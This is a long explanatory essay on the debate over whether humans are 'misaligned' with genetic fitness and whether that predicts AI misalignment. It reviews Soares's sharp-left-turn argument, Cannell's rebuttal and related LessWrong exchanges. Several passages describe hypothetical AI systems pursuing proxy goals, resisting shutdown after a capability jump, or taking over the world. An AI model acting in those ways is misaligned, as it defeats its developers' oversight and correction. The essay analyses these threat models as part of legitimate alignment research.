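# Can a Small Misalignment Be Predicted to Grow with Power? The Dispute over Humans and Genetic Fitness

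## The argument from human evolution and the dispute over its future

Natural selection shaped humans by favouring genes that spread, but hardly anyone tries to leave as many descendants as possible. Most people want sex, status, good food and a family of manageable size, and many use contraception. Yet there are about eight billion humans, far more than there are of any other great ape. People who work on AI safety argue about these facts because developers make AI systems by a process that resembles selection. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts a system towards whatever scores well on some measure, and nobody writes the system's goals by hand.

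One side of the dispute holds that people already have fewer descendants than they could, and that the reasons for this let us predict a far greater misalignment once humans, or AI systems with a similar history, have more power. Power here means the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, given its resources, technology and freedom from constraint. The other side calls this forecast speculation and points to the eight billion people alive today as evidence of humans' reproductive success.

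### Selection, fitness and proxies

Tooby and Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, describe selection as a feedback loop in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992). Organisms copy themselves, and occasionally a copy contains a random change. Most changes are harmful, but a few make the organism better at reproducing. These become more common over generations until the new design replaces the old one. Over many rounds, this process builds eyes, nervous systems and appetites. A change spreads because it helped organisms reproduce under the conditions of the time, not because of its future effects, and it can persist after those conditions end.

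In the loose sense, an optimiser is any process or agent that steers outcomes towards some target, such as natural selection, a training algorithm or a person making plans. AI researchers also use the word more strictly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser in this sense because the designer did the searching, not the cap.

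The target of selection is fitness, meaning success in passing on genes. There are two ways to measure it, and writers in this debate slide between them: the relative frequency of a gene in the gene pool, or the total number of copies. Either way a person's own children are only part of the sum, since relatives carry many of the same genes. Inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) therefore adds a person's effect on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. The biologist W. D. Hamilton put the idea into one line in 1964. Selection favours a helpful act if

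*br* > *c*,

where, in the wording of Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, *b* is the benefit in fitness to the recipient, *r* the relatedness of the recipient to the actor and *c* the cost in fitness to the actor. Full siblings have *r* = ½, so someone who forgoes one child to help a sister comes out ahead genetically only if the sister raises more than two extra children as a result. Childlessness alone does not prove that a person has failed by this measure, then, but it takes a good many nephews and nieces to make up for it.

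The simple form of Hamilton's rule assumes that costs and benefits are additive. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, extends it to cases where they are not, and Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, points out that Hamilton's idea of inclusive fitness as a property of one organism depends on the same assumption. The dispute over humans and AI is too coarse for these refinements to matter much.

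Natural selection shapes an animal's inherited mechanisms over generations, but it cannot adjust the animal's individual actions, which those mechanisms govern. Tooby and Cosmides therefore concluded that individual organisms are adaptation-executers and not fitness-maximisers. Organisms do what their inherited mechanisms lead them to do, whether or not that still helps them reproduce, rather than choosing each action for the descendants it would bring. In Tooby and Cosmides's example, a woman called Susan salts her eggs. The right question is what appetite for salt humans inherited, and how that appetite matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene (the epoch of ice ages that ended some 12,000 years ago), rather than how the salt raises Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides expected the goals that people and animals do hold to be of the order of "stay warm" or "protect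 your infant", and thought it probably impossible to build "maximize your fitness" into any computational system as a goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, brought the distinction into writing about AI. His *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) uses taste as its example. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most important food around, but now it leads them to ice cream. Sweetness was a proxy, a goal that correlated with the target of selection in past conditions but is not the same thing.

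Proxies can arise in machine learning in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze and 0 otherwise, in training mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things get identical scores in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. This is inner misalignment, in which a process selects for one thing but produces an optimiser that pursues another. Their other example is humans and evolution, though they warn in a footnote that the analogy would not "live up to intense scrutiny" and say they use it to explain the concepts and, to some extent, to show that such a thing can happen.

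### Soares's "sharp left turn"

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the human example to argue for more than that in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He starts with apes, whom selection for IGF caused to feel hunger and enjoy sex. They could not have eaten or mated for the sake of fitness, because they lacked the abstract reasoning that connects a meal to copies of a gene. Their human descendants acquired such reasoning and could apply it far beyond the problems that had shaped it. People landed on the moon, for example, without many generations of selection for rocket engineering. Humans could then have begun to eat and mate by calculating what would spread their genes, but they went on valuing food and sex, used their new intelligence to get more of both, and invented condoms. Soares remarks that even clever people who badly want more accurate beliefs show no wish to rewire themselves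 to enjoy a meal only as a means to reproduction.

Soares expects AI to follow the same pattern. In his scenario, a company trains a system until it looks aligned, meaning that it seems to pursue what its makers intend. At some point the system, or a successor, begins to perform well far outside its training conditions, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. Soares calls this the sharp left turn, and he expects the system's skills to carry over to the new conditions without its alignment.

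Soares also gives a general reason to expect the asymmetry, since one case from natural history would be thin support for such a claim. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, because the tasks share a logical structure, just as every problem about sharing out apples relies on arithmetic. A system that keeps improving will tend to learn those lessons. They don't determine which goals the system uses its competence to pursue, and no comparable pull draws that "free parameter" towards the developers' wishes. Instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with other goals, also push the system away from those wishes. Survival, wealth and numbers are examples. Soares imagines a firm that trains its AI, in a range of video games, to let certain characters remove it from play. The firm concludes that it has solved the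 problem of shutdown. After the left turn the training fails, because a system that can plan well can also see that staying switched on serves nearly any aim it might have.

Soares says that much of this summarises his view without fully defending it. He grants that human developers, who can foresee the trouble, have better chances than selection had. He also concedes that his model predicts little new evidence before the turn that would persuade a sceptic, so people who doubt it now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late. That makes the human case unusually important to the argument. He describes it as the one real example of intelligence being developed that anyone can examine.

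### Cannell's reply

Jacob Cannell (2023) thinks the example shows the opposite. His post *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, published on the web forum LessWrong in October that year, treats evolution as an optimiser whose measure of success is roughly the number of copies of the genes that define humans. By that measure, he estimates, humans have done more than four orders of magnitude better than a typical great ape species. Evolution's success by this measure therefore increased after it produced a powerful new kind of optimiser, the human brain.

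Cannell would count it as a failure if a species became too intelligent to reproduce and died out. If that happened often, he argues, we should expect to find traces, such as the ruins of cities built by an extinct relative of the elephant, but he knows of none. He concedes that the evidence is biased, since a species that had failed in this way would not exist now to discuss it. One of his commenters pointed out that the ruins would also be missing if intelligence like ours is very rare.

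Cannell says Soares's point about condoms commits the "naive engineer fallacy", which is to criticize a detail of a design while ignoring how well the whole performs. He argues that a brain that consciously calculated fitness would probably have worked poorly. He later added that the brain runs on about 20 watts, and that with so little power a bundle of proxies does better than explicit reasoning from a single goal. He also disputes the history. Forms of the condom go back at least 5,000 years, and many premodern peoples knew herbal contraceptives, so he concludes that humans have probably been able to separate sex from children for most of their existence and have multiplied anyway. He adds that some people do pursue descendants on purpose, citing the old nobility's talk of bloodlines and imagining a Sumerian of 1000 BC who lived for the success of his progeny and kin.

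He does not count individual failures against his argument, because selection requires them. In many species, only a small fraction of individuals ever reproduce. He argues that success should be measured for the species as a whole.

Cannell compares evolution to the whole technological economy that produces AI systems, and brains to the resulting population of systems. If the two processes are alike, he expects a similar level of success in aggregate, though not in every system. He allows one large exception, in which a single AI suddenly takes over the world. There would then be no population over which individual deviations could average out, and the comparison would no longer be reassuring.

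### The exchange with TekhneMakre

In the comments under Cannell's post, the LessWrong contributor TekhneMakre objected first to the measure. Selection within a species promotes genes that raise their own relative frequency, whatever happens to the total population. TekhneMakre described a gene A whose carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, while every copy of A makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the reverse effects. In a habitat with room for a fixed number of animals, A takes over, even if this drives the species extinct, and B disappears. TekhneMakre concluded that selection had not optimized for a large human population, and that by the measure of relative gene frequency, people plainly do less than they could "given the opportunities available to them". Cannell answered that selection also acts on larger groups, and that humans succeed on any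 reasonable choice of measure.

Cannell and TekhneMakre then discussed the matter in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue published on 19 October 2023. Cannell puts his case in symbols. Let *E*(*W*) be the score of a world *W* on evolution's measure, and *B*(*W*) its score by the goals that human brains pursue. He argues that for about ten thousand years people have mostly pushed the world towards high *B*, and that *E* became very large even though nobody was aiming for it. He concludes that any difference between *E* and *B* has had little net effect.

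TekhneMakre replied that human goals deserve no special credit for population growth, because almost any goals would have produced it. People develop technology for their own reasons, technology brings power, and for now a more powerful humanity is also a more numerous one. TekhneMakre therefore considered this growth an instrumental success and looked for what people want in what they do when instrumental needs do not bind them. Few men are keen to donate sperm, and very many couples who could raise children take care not to conceive, which suggests that people do not want to maximise IGF. TekhneMakre also felt revulsion at the thought of a humanity made up only of copies of oneself, which a true maximiser of IGF would desire.

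The dialogue changed TekhneMakre's mind on one point, which is that it makes little sense to say humans are misaligned with evolution's values, because selection makes no plans and has no preferences about the distant future. TekhneMakre still holds that a process selected very hard for one thing and produced a general planner that tries to achieve another. TekhneMakre calls this "selection-misalignment", and it is close to what inner misalignment means here. The argument about AI needs no stronger claim, since a training algorithm has no preferences either.

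### What divides them

By the end the two agreed that humanity is very numerous, that most individuals do not aim at IGF, and that a few, such as the most prolific sperm donors, come close to doing so. Cannell even hopes that humans will some day stop being tied to "be fruitful and multiply", and he accepts that evolution's success so far may not last.

TekhneMakre and Cannell disagree about whether a prediction of humanity's future can support the argument. TekhneMakre holds that people visibly optimise for things other than inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), and say so, and will therefore predictably score very low on IGF once they have the power to get what they want. Today's misalignment, according to TekhneMakre, is "fuzzier, and has to be judged against counterfactuals", which means asking how much IGF a modern person could have by really trying. Cannell's rule is "We update on historical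 evidence only, not our future predictions." He says it is circular to use a forecast that humans will fail evolution's test to argue that such failures are likely. TekhneMakre rejects this charge because people's present intentions are themselves historical evidence.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), a long review of the debate, also presents the opposing case that alignment carries over further than capabilities do, but its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. *A lot of people want kids*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, repeats with little hedging the forecast that people with more technology would probably make even fewer copies of their genes.

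The dispute involves two independent questions. The first is which baseline to compare the actual result with. Cannell compares humanity with extinction, or with an ordinary ape. TekhneMakre compares people with the attainable best, which is what an agent with the same opportunities would achieve if it aimed only at the target. If *E* is the actual result and *E*\* the attainable best, the shortfall is *E*\* − *E* and the share achieved is *E*/*E*\*. Suppose, leaving relatives aside, that a person has two children and could have had ten. The shortfall is eight and the share achieved is one fifth, but compared with a baseline of no children, the same result looks like a great success.

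The second question is whether a measured shortfall can be extrapolated. Another of Cannell's commenters described two possible worlds. In World A, the drives humans inherited serve as proxies for fitness only while conditions stay fairly close to the ancestral ones and people's power stays limited. Beyond that point, Goodhart's law applies. A proxy tends to diverge from its target when something optimises it hard, so humans end up with a small fraction of the fitness they could have had. In World B, the drives are robust enough that people keep leaving many descendants however powerful they become. The commenter thought we probably live in World A, and asked what anyone could observe today that would distinguish the two.

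## What human fitness should be compared with

A population of eight billion people can count as a success or a failure by evolution's measure, depending on what we compare it with. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* noticed that Cannell kept stressing how much worse humans could have done, for example if nobody had cared about children or kin. The commenter wanted to stress how much better they could have done, for example if men spent their life savings to donate sperm, but added that this was hardly a disagreement, since both points are true.

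Some notation helps here. Let *F* be the set of things an agent could do in its situation, and *E*(*a*) the fitness that follows if it does *a*. The attainable best is the highest value in the set:

*E*\* = the maximum of *E*(*a*) over all *a* in *F*.

If *E* is the actual result and *s* = *E*/*E*\* is the share achieved, the shortfall is still *E*\* − *E*, or (1 − *s*)*E*\*. A share of one fifth can therefore mean a shortfall of eight children or of eight billion people. The shortfall also depends heavily on *F*. Adding an option to *F* can raise *E*\* but never lower it, so a new fertility treatment can increase a woman's shortfall even if she does nothing differently. Extinction and an ordinary ape species are simpler baselines because using them doesn't require deciding what was possible.

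### Extinction, an ape species and the attainable best

Cannell's strictest standard for failure is extinction, which scores zero. In the comments he says that alignment has failed only if the species goes extinct. This is a pass-or-fail test, which humans pass with eight billion people and would also pass with two hundred. One commenter agreed that humans meet this standard but called it very low. Cannell sets it there because the AI scenario he is answering also ends in extinction, with nothing left of what people value.

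His other baseline is an ordinary ape. He does not show how he reached his figure of more than four orders of magnitude, but it is easy to reproduce. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected 8.2 billion people for July 2026, and State of the Apes' *Apes Overview* gives survey estimates for the seven other great ape species. Comparing headcounts gives about the same ratio as comparing gene copies, because people and apes both carry two copies of nearly every gene.

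| Species | Estimated wild population | People per ape |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 306,000–673,000 | 12,000–27,000 |
| Western gorilla | 362,000 | 23,000 |
| Bornean orangutan | 100,000 | 82,000 |
| Bonobo | at least 15,000–20,000 | up to 410,000–550,000 |
| Sumatran orangutan | under 14,000 | over 585,000 |
| Eastern gorilla | 4,800 | 1.7 million |
| Tapanuli orangutan | under 800 | over 10 million |

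The chimpanzee row adds up four subspecies. The lower figure for the rarest of them comes from CITES's *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2018), a draft status report for the treaty on wildlife trade. Cannell refers to the expected score of a randomly drawn great ape species, which is the mean. The mean of the seven populations is between about 115,000 and 168,000, so the human population is 49,000 to 71,000 times larger, or 4.7 to 4.9 orders of magnitude. Humans outnumber the median species, the bonobo, by more than five orders of magnitude, and even chimpanzees, at the top of their range, by slightly more than four, so Cannell's figure holds for every reasonable way of picking the typical ape.

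The ape counts are rough because surveyors mostly estimate them from the nests the animals build each night, which leaves out infants. State of the Apes notes that definitive, up-to-date figures do not exist for every species. A more serious problem is that humans have lowered the baseline themselves. CITES lists poaching, habitat loss and disease as the main threats to the African apes, and reports that Grauer's gorilla, one of the two kinds of eastern gorilla, fell from an estimated 16,900 animals in 1995 to 3,800 by 2015. If the average ape species were ten times as numerous as it is now, humanity's lead would shrink to between 4,900 and 7,100 to one, which is less than four orders of magnitude. The lead would still be enormous, but it is odd to measure a species' success by a score it can raise by destroying its neighbours' habitat.

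Another commenter preferred to compare species by total body mass, and noted that only cattle then outrank humans, because people breed them for food. Cattle genes have spread widely, but this doesn't show that a cow's aims are well suited to spreading them. A high level of genetic fitness may therefore have little to do with an animal's aims.

No survey measures the attainable best. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) argued that people regularly trade off descendants against other things they value. Ben Pace suspected in the comments that a world whose inhabitants did not do this would hold 10 to 1,000 times as many people as ours. That puts *E*\* between 82 billion and 8.2 trillion, and humanity's share between 10 and 0.1 per cent. The range is one person's guess in a comment thread, and I would not rely on either end of it. But it shows how a population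 of 8.2 billion can be tens of thousands of times larger than that of an ape species and still be a small fraction of what was possible.

### A person's share and a species' numbers

All these scores measure the success of the species by total copies, whereas TekhneMakre's complaint was about persons and relative frequency. Relative frequency can rank people or gene variants, but it cannot measure how well humanity as a whole has done, because human genes make up 100 per cent of the human gene pool whether there are eight billion people or eight thousand. For one person, the choice of measure hardly matters. TekhneMakre says in the comments under So8res's post that counting descendants is a fair approximation to relative frequency until someone's actions noticeably change the total population.

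For a whole species the measures can diverge completely, as TekhneMakre's example of two genes shows. Gene A helps its carriers at the expense of the species, and gene B does the reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraction *p* of the animals carry A. Non-carriers each leave 1.10 − 0.30*p* offspring, and carriers leave 5 per cent more. While A is rare, each animal leaves about 1.1 offspring and the species grows. Carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers, so *p* keeps rising. Once it passes about 0.4, the population shrinks. When every animal carries A, each leaves only 0.84 offspring, so numbers fall by 16 per cent a generation until none remain. B dies out because its carriers always leave slightly fewer offspring than their neighbours, even though a species made up of B carriers would have grown fastest.

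TekhneMakre adds that the example relies on a habitat of fixed capacity, and that selection comes closer to favouring total numbers while a species still has room to grow. With the numbers above, though, A spreads even on an empty continent, because it harms carriers and non-carriers alike. It could be stopped if the animals live in herds that rarely mix, since herds full of A dwindle and others take over their land. Cannell similarly answers that species consist of local groups with limited gene flow between them, and that selection among larger units has produced defences against DNA that copies itself at its host's expense. Another commenter objected that a gene could cut a population from a million to ten, reach a frequency of 100 per cent and so get a perfect score even though the population had nearly died out.

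TekhneMakre grants that no living animal will carry a gene that wipes out its species, but holds that competition within the gene pool accounts for nearly all of the evolution of complex organs such as brains. Cannell thinks this is beside the point, and in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* he compares evolution to a large corporation, which still pursues profit even though most of its innovation may come from rivalry between employees. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because managers can stop an employee from ruining a corporation, but nothing so reliable stops a gene from wiping out its species. A reply under Cannell's post also points out that any search would count as successful if we could pick an extreme result and declare afterwards that it was the target.

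In the comparison with AI, relative frequency corresponds to the score a training algorithm uses to choose between adjustments. Total copies are closer to what developers hope to get from the project as a whole. TekhneMakre wants to compare fitness with the score and Cannell with the developers' hopes, which explains much of why they don't address each other's arguments.

The difference also determines whether we can add up individual shortfalls. Suppose a hundred mothers have two children each, so that, leaving out the fathers, each mother accounts for 1 per cent of the next generation. If one has ten children while the rest still have two, her share rises to 10/208, or 4.8 per cent. If ten is the maximum, any one mother could have had 4.8 per cent, so each falls short by 3.8 percentage points. But the hundred maximum shares add up to 481 per cent of the next generation, so the mothers cannot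 all reach them together. If they all have ten children, there are 1,000 children and each mother's share is still 1 per cent. If the land can feed only 200 of those children, the total does not rise either. The group therefore falls short only in total copies, and only if there is room for the extra 800 children.

Cannell argues that a population can be perfectly aligned even when nearly every member is almost completely misaligned, because individual deviations average out. That works if the deviations point in different directions, but a larger population will not average out a preference for small families that most people share.

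TekhneMakre asks whether a childless person would have had children by simply trying. Cannell replies that evolution makes no such distinction, and that dying young and choosing not to reproduce are failures of different organs. He is right about selection, but anyone who wants to learn about people's aims needs to tell the two cases apart. Counting children doesn't separate them, but the shortfall between the children people had and the number they could have had does. A boy who dies of an infection that nobody could have cured had no children and could have had none, so his shortfall is zero. A healthy couple who prefer to travel also have no children, but they might have had eight.

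What counts as a copy is also uncertain. In a comment on So8res's post, TurnTrout observes that the history of selection fits a target of copying genomes and a target of copying the same information in any medium equally well. If people one day moved into computers, they would score zero on the first target and might score very high on the second. Present scores are the same either way, since all human genes are still DNA.

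### What the imagined maximiser keeps fixed

To estimate what a person could have achieved, we have to imagine someone in their place who cares only about fitness, and decide how much else to change. Pace changes little except what the person cares about. Pace estimates that a woman could historically have had at most about 50 children, one every nine months throughout her fertile years. Doctors can now remove and store a woman's eggs, of which she has hundreds of thousands, and other women can carry the children. Pace suspects that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way, and a few could have tens of thousands, by persuading infertile women to use their eggs or by paying surrogates. A mother of two has achieved 4 per cent of the maximum if it is 50 children, and 0.02 per cent if it is 10,000.

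Only a few women could reach the figure of 10,000 genetic children, because somebody has to carry each child. Leaving twins aside, women cannot on average have more genetic children than pregnancies. If one woman can have at most 50 pregnancies, the average cannot exceed 50 either, however many eggs clinics store. Pace accounts for this by imagining a world where poor women spend more than half their lives pregnant with rich women's children. The most one woman can attain is therefore 200 times the highest possible average, and much of it depends on other women not competing for the same surrogates.

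Shoshannah Tekofsky replied that the plan ignores what other people would do. She argued that any woman who tried it would face a severe backlash and would have to find surrogates willing to risk condemnation or prosecution. The strategy would also have to keep working after her death, because people might shun her children. Tekofsky pointed to the public reaction to eugenics and to the gene editing of babies. This is a fair objection to the number, since a fitness maximiser would face the same laws and public opinion as anyone else. It lowers *E*\* by an amount that varies between countries, but not to two children, because a third or fourth child in an ordinary family causes no scandal.

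Her second argument, which goes much further, is that some people maximise fitness with the hand they were dealt, including their intelligence and emotions. Someone may recognise the best course but be too frightened to take it. If we treat such traits as constraints, we need to limit which ones count. Otherwise a dislike of pregnancy or a love of travel could count too, and eventually everyone would be achieving the best fitness they could. A workable rule is to include only what would still stand in the way if the person's aims were different, such as laws, lack of money and ignorance. Fear qualifies only if it works like a paralysis that no change of aim would lift, because otherwise it is one of the motives we are trying to assess.

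We should also allow for what people in the past knew. Cannell's Sumerian, who lived for the success of his descendants, could not have aimed at inclusive genetic fitness by name, because the concept dates from 1964. Compared with a maximiser who had the same knowledge, he may have done very well.

Cannell himself takes the brain's 20 watts as the limit, and he thinks a bundle of proxies does better than explicit calculation on that much power. In his comparison, selection chooses among brain designs, and the best attainable design is the one that does best on average over many lives and conditions, though it may miss opportunities in some of them. Soares concedes part of this, calling it a reasonable counterargument that no small psychological change would greatly raise a person's fitness, since evolution should already have found any such change.

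Tekofsky turned her argument into an essay, now titled *Deprecated*, where commenters discussed the effort that computation takes. One accepted that in ancestral conditions, thinking up unusual ways of having descendants was probably not worth the effort, but argued that this effort can't explain why people today pass up opportunities such as sperm donation. Another commenter, Gwern, considered the fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm to treat patients, who look like the best candidates for real maximisers. As far as Gwern knew, none of them had bribed colleagues to use him as their only donor, and none had spent his few million dollars of savings on a dozen surrogates. Gwern argued that incompetence couldn't explain this, because they only had to write a cheque. Tekofsky answered that she had presumed surrogacy to be mostly illegal, as she understood it to be in Europe, but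 she withdrew the essay's claim and said she had been using the word "optimizer" in a looser, everyday sense.

The doctors show that people with ordinary brains could have had more children with little extra thought if they had wanted to. This doesn't mean selection could have built a brain that reliably wanted to, since in the Pleistocene nobody could pay a surrogate or knew about genes. Cannell may well be right that humans come close to the best design selection could have reached, and TekhneMakre may well also be right that most living people are far from the best they could do.

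Soares goes to the opposite extreme from Tekofsky. He asks whether readers would agree to die if something else used their atoms to maximise the spread of their genes. He means this as a test of what people want. If it were used as a baseline for human fitness, it would hold only matter fixed, and every creature that has ever lived would fall far short of it.

### Shortfall and regret

Decision theorists already use this subtraction and call it regret. Under a rule that Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the regret of an act is the best payoff available in the circumstances minus the payoff of the act, and a cautious person picks the act with the smallest worst-case regret. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers add up the gap over time. If the best policy in some comparison class would have earned *V*\*(*T*) over *T* rounds and the program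 earned *V*(*T*), its regret is

*R*(*T*) = *V*\*(*T*) − *V*(*T*).

A good learner makes mistakes early but brings its average regret, *R*(*T*)/*T*, towards zero. The share achieved is analogous to the competitive ratio, which computer scientists use to judge algorithms that must act without knowing future inputs.

Researchers who report regret have to state the comparison class, which people arguing about human fitness seldom do. These researchers also distinguish between two ways of calculating regret. The usual calculation changes the action and holds everything else fixed, which is misleading when other players would have reacted. Policy regret reruns the whole sequence with those reactions included. Tekofsky's backlash and the competition among the hundred mothers are both reactions of this kind.

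Regret differs from the shortfall in one respect that matters here. A learning program receives the reward it is supposed to maximise, so its regret usually reflects ignorance. Nobody receives a reward in gene copies, and a person may fall short through ignorance, through weakness or through wanting something else. One of the commenters on *Deprecated* asked whether a chess program that cares only about winning is still a maximiser if a better program beats it. We can answer by splitting the shortfall. Let *E*′ be what the same person, with the same knowledge and abilities, would achieve by aiming at fitness. Then

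*E*\* − *E* = (*E*\* − *E*′) + (*E*′ − *E*).

If a flawless planner could have had 100 children, an ordinary person who tried hard could have had ten, and the actual number is two, then limited ability accounts for 90 of the missing 98 children and different aims account for the other 8. The losing chess program falls short only because of limited ability, while a program that played to protect its queen would fall short because of its different aim, however well it calculated. Only a shortfall caused by different aims is evidence of inner misalignment, so the most extreme estimates of how many children a woman could have from her eggs add less to the argument than whether parents of two could have had a third child if they had tried.

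### When a tiny share is still a lot

lc, a commenter on So8res's post, remarked that 10⁻¹⁸ of the utility a perfectly aligned AI would have brought us is "basically nothing". If so, the distance from extinction that Cannell points to is worth very little when the attainable maximum is large enough.

lc's remark is about utility, and whether it also applies to the number of lives depends on how utility grows with that number. Suppose the best possible future contains 10³⁰ good lives. A fraction of 10⁻¹⁸ of those is a trillion lives, more than a hundred times the number of people alive now, and the remark sounds absurd when the alternative is that nobody lives at all. If utility is proportional to the number of lives, the remark is still correct, because a certain trillion is worth exactly as much as one chance in 10¹⁸ of the full future. Anyone who holds this view should give up the trillion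 for slightly better odds. If utility instead grows with the logarithm of the number, the trillion scores 12 and the full future 30, so the smaller future has 40 per cent of the attainable utility and the remark doesn't apply to it.

Level matters most near a threshold, such as the minimum population a species needs to continue. Someone who wants to know whether people will survive advanced AI could therefore be satisfied with a tiny share of a vast total. Share matters in competition, where a gene whose carriers leave ten offspring each will still disappear if everyone else leaves eleven. It also helps us work out what an agent is trying to do, as long as we count only the part of the gap that different aims would close.

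Cannell imagines a slightly misaligned AI that leaves humanity alive and enormously increases what people value. Soares predicts that an AI that cared about goodness only as much as humans care about their genetic fitness would not make the future particularly good. The same future could fit both descriptions. For example, a future ten thousand times better than the present would be a larger gain than people have made in all of history, but if the best attainable future were ten million times better than the present, people would have only a thousandth of what they could have had.

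## Whether present aims are evidence about the future

Nobody has seen what people would do with far more power than they have now, so the forecast that they would achieve far less genetic fitness than they could must be based on something other than direct observation. Cannell thinks the argument for this forecast assumes its conclusion, and one version of the argument does.

### The charge of circularity

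lc wrote that version out as a short dialogue in the comments on So8res's post. A pessimist expects AI to end up misaligned, as humans did with genetic fitness. A critic replies that humans seem to be doing well all the same, and that a spacefaring civilisation would include vastly more people who choose to keep ordinary bodies running on something like DNA. The pessimist answers that this won't happen, because misaligned AI will kill everybody. So the pessimist brings in the human example to show that AI will be misaligned, and then defends the example by assuming that AI will be misaligned. peralice (2026), in *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, finds the same fault in forecasts of human extinction. Apart from natural disasters, which have nothing to do with people's aims, the only cause of extinction peralice can imagine is superintelligent AI.

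Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that starts with every computable hypothesis, favours the simple ones and drops those that conflict with what it observes. In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell points out that it learns only from observations, never from its own predictions. He takes this as a general rule, because a mind that treated its forecasts as data would soon lose touch with reality.

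The rule is sound, but it only forbids counting a forecast as an observation. We can still derive a forecast from what we have observed and then ask what else would follow if it came true. Let *F* be the claim that much more powerful humans will achieve a tiny share of the fitness open to them, and *G* the claim that optimisers produced by selection or training generally abandon the target once they become powerful. If *D* is everything observed so far, then

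P(*G* | *D*) = P(*G* | *F*, *D*) × P(*F* | *D*) + P(*G* | not *F*, *D*) × (1 − P(*F* | *D*)).

Suppose, for illustration, that *G* is 80 per cent likely if *F* is true and 30 per cent likely if it is false. Someone who thinks *F* is 50 per cent likely should then think *G* is 55 per cent likely. If evidence about people's aims raises *F* to 70 per cent, and affects *G* only through *F*, then *G* rises to 65 per cent. Observing *F* would have raised *G* to 80 per cent. A forecast of *F* therefore supports *G* less strongly than observing *F* would, but it still supports it. The reasoning is circular only if someone reaches the 70 per cent by assuming *G*.

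The simplest way to avoid the circle is to suppose that AI goes well. One of Cannell's commenters did this, saying that even the good outcomes probably leave DNA-based life behind. Another imagined a glorious future with aligned AI in which everyone is a cyborg, an uploaded mind (a person running as software on a computer) or a swarm of tiny machines, and no DNA is left. A forecast like this can't assume that AI will be misaligned, because it stipulates the opposite. It rests on four premises:

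1. People today have aims other than spreading their genes, and we can find out what those aims are.
2. The same aims, or similar ones, will guide people who have much more power.
3. Those people will be able to get what they want.
4. The outcomes they want will contain few copies of whatever selection favoured.

Only the premise about people's present aims concerns something we can observe now.

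### Stated and felt intentions

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre counts people's "stated and felt intentions" as historical evidence, and Cannell had already accepted the principle in an exchange about AI. A commenter asked him to imagine that researchers could read an AI's internal states and saw it plotting to kill them. The commenter argued that this would be strong evidence of a sharp left turn, even while everyone was still alive. Cannell agreed that observed mental states are valid evidence, and said he objected only to predicting that an AI will kill you and then treating that prediction as evidence. The commenter replied that transhumanists, who hope to overcome human biological limits with technology, already announce that they will drop their bodies at the first opportunity. By the same principle, people's plans can be evidence before they act on them.

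The remaining dispute is over how reliable such reports are. TekhneMakre, who had already pointed to contraception and the shortage of keen sperm donors, also reported "actively hoping and plotting" to end the regime in which DNA copies increase, and thought others probably were too. Another commenter said that nearly everyone whose opinion they knew would like to transcend or end biological life, but conceded that this sample might represent only people involved in AI. Cannell doubted that it represented even them, since he thinks most transhumanists would find the end of biological life abhorrent. He does hope that people will some day stop being tied to multiplying, and a commenter said this made him misaligned with evolution himself. Cannell admitted to being "somewhat misaligned" if the target is literal DNA, but noted that he was having children and that he is not a species in any case.

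Cannell also compares these opinions to those of people around 1900, which he says would have been little use for predicting 2023. He is right that people in 1900 could not have described today's technology or politics, but this forecast is narrower. It concerns what people do when they get a better way to achieve something they already want. Many couples in 1900 were trying to limit their families with unreliable methods, and anyone who knew this could have guessed that reliable ones would be popular. TekhneMakre's evidence is weaker because, unlike the desire to control family size in 1900, the desire to be uploaded is rare outside a small circle.

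It is harder to say whether today's aims will last. *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, by dynomight, gives evidence both ways. Writing an essay about how selection produced the desires for status, friends and partners did essentially nothing to weaken dynomight's own interest in them. This suggests that understanding fitness isn't enough to make people pursue it. But dynomight also suspects that someone raised among people who saw children as the central purpose of life would want children much more, so present intentions partly reflect present culture.

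Alex Flint, commenting on So8res's post, adds that people can be wrong about their aims and then make the false belief true by acting on it. Some young adults, for example, wrongly believe that they value money most, and over a lifetime of acting on that belief they increasingly behave as if they did. A person's stated aims may therefore describe their future aims more accurately than their present ones.

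### Success through instrumental goals

Cannell relies on what humanity has done and discounts what people say they want. TekhneMakre replies that almost any goals would have made humanity numerous. If people cared above all about descendants, we would expect the population to rise as farming and medicine improved. But we would expect the same if they cared about comfort, security or winning wars, because people who want those things also need food, health and allies. Both hypotheses predict a population of eight billion about equally well, so we can't use that figure to decide which is true.

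People free of instrumental needs would be a better test. No such people exist, but the rich and powerful come closer than most. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* observes that most tyrants did not try to use their power to have thousands of children. In the dialogue, Cannell brought up Elon Musk, who was on track for very high genetic fitness without seeming to aim at it. TekhneMakre agreed that Musk and prolific kings show that something in humans keeps track of the number of offspring, but asked how many sperm donations Musk could make if he really tried. One of Cannell's commenters noted that rich people buy yachts with money that could have paid for more children.

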